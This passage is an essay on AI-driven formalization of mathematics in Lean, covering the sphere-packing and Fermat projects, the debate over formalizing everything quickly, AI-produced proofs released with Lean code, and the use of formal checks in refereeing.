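Experience with sphere packing suggests that cleaning up the August code would be a mistake. A human team was already formalizing Maryna Viazovska's results when the company Math Inc produced an AI-written version. The team continued with the eight-dimensional case and tried to tidy the AI's code, but tidying it wasn't worth the effort, so they discarded it and wrote a better version, again with plenty of help from AI. Hariharan (2026), in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, uses this project to distinguish verifying a theorem from "canonising" it, which means turning it into code that a library can use.

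Avigad and colleagues conclude that the August code "probably has little ongoing value". Buzzard is one of the seven people who signed that judgment, yet in September he told Anthropic that AI formalizations are "now robust enough to be built upon". The two statements can both be true, because the agents built many layers of proof on one another's lemmas and the whole thing compiled, but other people may not want to build on it.

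Anthropic has already reused material from August by giving it to the November agents. The Imperial project could perhaps reuse some of the agents' work too. Its proof starts with Mazur's theorem, which the project planned to assume. The agents proved the part of the theorem required for this step, except for some small exponents that the regular-primes code covers. If the definitions are compatible, Buzzard could import this result and remove Mazur's theorem from his list of assumptions.

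He would then depend on a large, fragile codebase. It might be better to have an AI write a shorter proof of the same result, using the August version as a guide to which lemmas are true and useful.

### Formalize everything now, or do it well?

In *Formalize everything, now!*, Asher (2026) argues that automatic formalization now works at scale and that people should use it to build a formal library of all known mathematics. He endorses Jared Duker Lichtman's call for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project.

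The technology is less of an obstacle than it was. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes formalizing several research results with collaborators in two or three weeks. One was a 145-page paper he wrote with Vicol, which took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines of Lean, or almost 1,900 lines per page. In April he had not expected to be formalizing his own papers by the end of the year. Formalization also doesn't always require a company's budget. Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

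Avigad and colleagues also want nearly all of mathematics formalized, but they object to rushing it. They argue that a formal proof of a theorem nobody doubts is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics. They write that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all", and they fear that a rushed effort would discourage good research and waste millions of dollars on libraries nobody uses.

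I find the last claim too strong, because the sphere-packing team could discard the bad code and carry on. The worry about incentives is more convincing. A student may get little credit for carefully formalizing a theorem that a machine has already formalized, and a funder may see no reason to pay for it.

Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts more weight on correctness. He cares that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilization. By that standard, even a proof that nobody reads has some value. Filippo Nuccio, a Mathlib maintainer speaking only for himself, takes nearly the opposite view in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026). He sees formalizing as a way for people to understand mathematics, and that understanding as its real product.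 If he is right, much of the value of formalizing is lost when agents do it.

Other mathematicians object to AI more broadly. Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) reports that Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, has said he will not use AI. Scholze compares recent elliptic curves that set records for rank, the number of independent rational points that never reach zero when repeatedly added to themselves. The curve of rank 29 came with a geometric explanation, but the new curves of rank 30 and 31 came only with equations, and Scholze says "We didn't *learn* anything really". Buzzard accepts that machine proofs currently give great confidence and little idea of where the new ideas are, but he still wakes up every morning excited about the future of his field.

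On 20 November theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, said they would rather read a thousand-page human proof attempt, then under review, than "something inscrutable" from a proprietary system. Frank Calegari (2026) shares the complaint about readability in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, where he calls the papers OpenAI released in October "atrociously written" and says that some are wrong. But he thinks mathematicians should spend their effort on what they control, such as how they hire, publish and train students.

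On 1 December, Terence Tao told a US House subcommittee that AI had ended the scarcity of proofs. He compared this to the green revolution, which replaced famine with unhealthy diets and unsustainable farming.

### New theorems that arrive with Lean code

A formal proof can settle real doubt about a new theorem. Avigad and colleagues grant this about OpenAI's solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They find the written proof mostly incomprehensible but accept that the Lean version leaves little doubt that the result is correct.

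A larger example followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had produced with Claude. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). Anthropic had written in September that a formal proof should not replace an exposition people can understand, but a four-page note can explain little of a proof that long.

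Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, with Lean versions. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) reported the releases. On 4 December, OpenAI released a result on exotic four-dimensional spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) reports that Lean has checked the main result.

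Readers still need to check what the Lean code proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

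Checking a theorem's formal statement can be a big job in itself. For Fermat's Last Theorem it only means reading three short definitions, but other theorems need far more. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which says that every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

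He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This is good protection against a list that is too short, but not against one that is too long, because a definition that lets in extra groups makes the theorem easier to prove.

### Refereeing and the older literature

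Buzzard told Anthropic that automatic formalization will lighten the load on referees and root out errors in existing papers. Both jobs differ from proving a theorem. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish finding some Lean proof of a statement from faithfully translating a paper's argument. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written proof. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in written mathematics is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result doesn't stop an AI from translating most papers correctly, so the mismatches they found in practice are more worrying for a referee.

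Agents that check the literature will have to report where their proofs depart from it. If a team of today's agents had tried to formalize Wiles's manuscript in the summer of 1993, they might have found another way around the gap in its argument and returned a complete Lean proof. The theorem would have been proved, but the manuscript would still have been wrong, and a referee who checked only whether Lean accepted the proof would not have known.

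Buzzard has begun with theorem statements. Xena's *The Annals Challenge* presents 50 recent theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, that his postdocs have stated in Lean. The theorems cover about 20 percent of the papers the journal has published since 2020, and the team added many of the necessary definitions to Mathlib. The grant behind this work aims to produce hundreds of statements from top journals as targets for AI systems, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's page *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements*.

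As in November, people would supply the statements and agents would write the proofs, but this time people wouldn't provide milestones. If the agents prove one of these theorems, readers can trust it even if the published argument has a gap. If they fail, someone will have to read the paper to find out whether the argument is flawed or the agents just got stuck.
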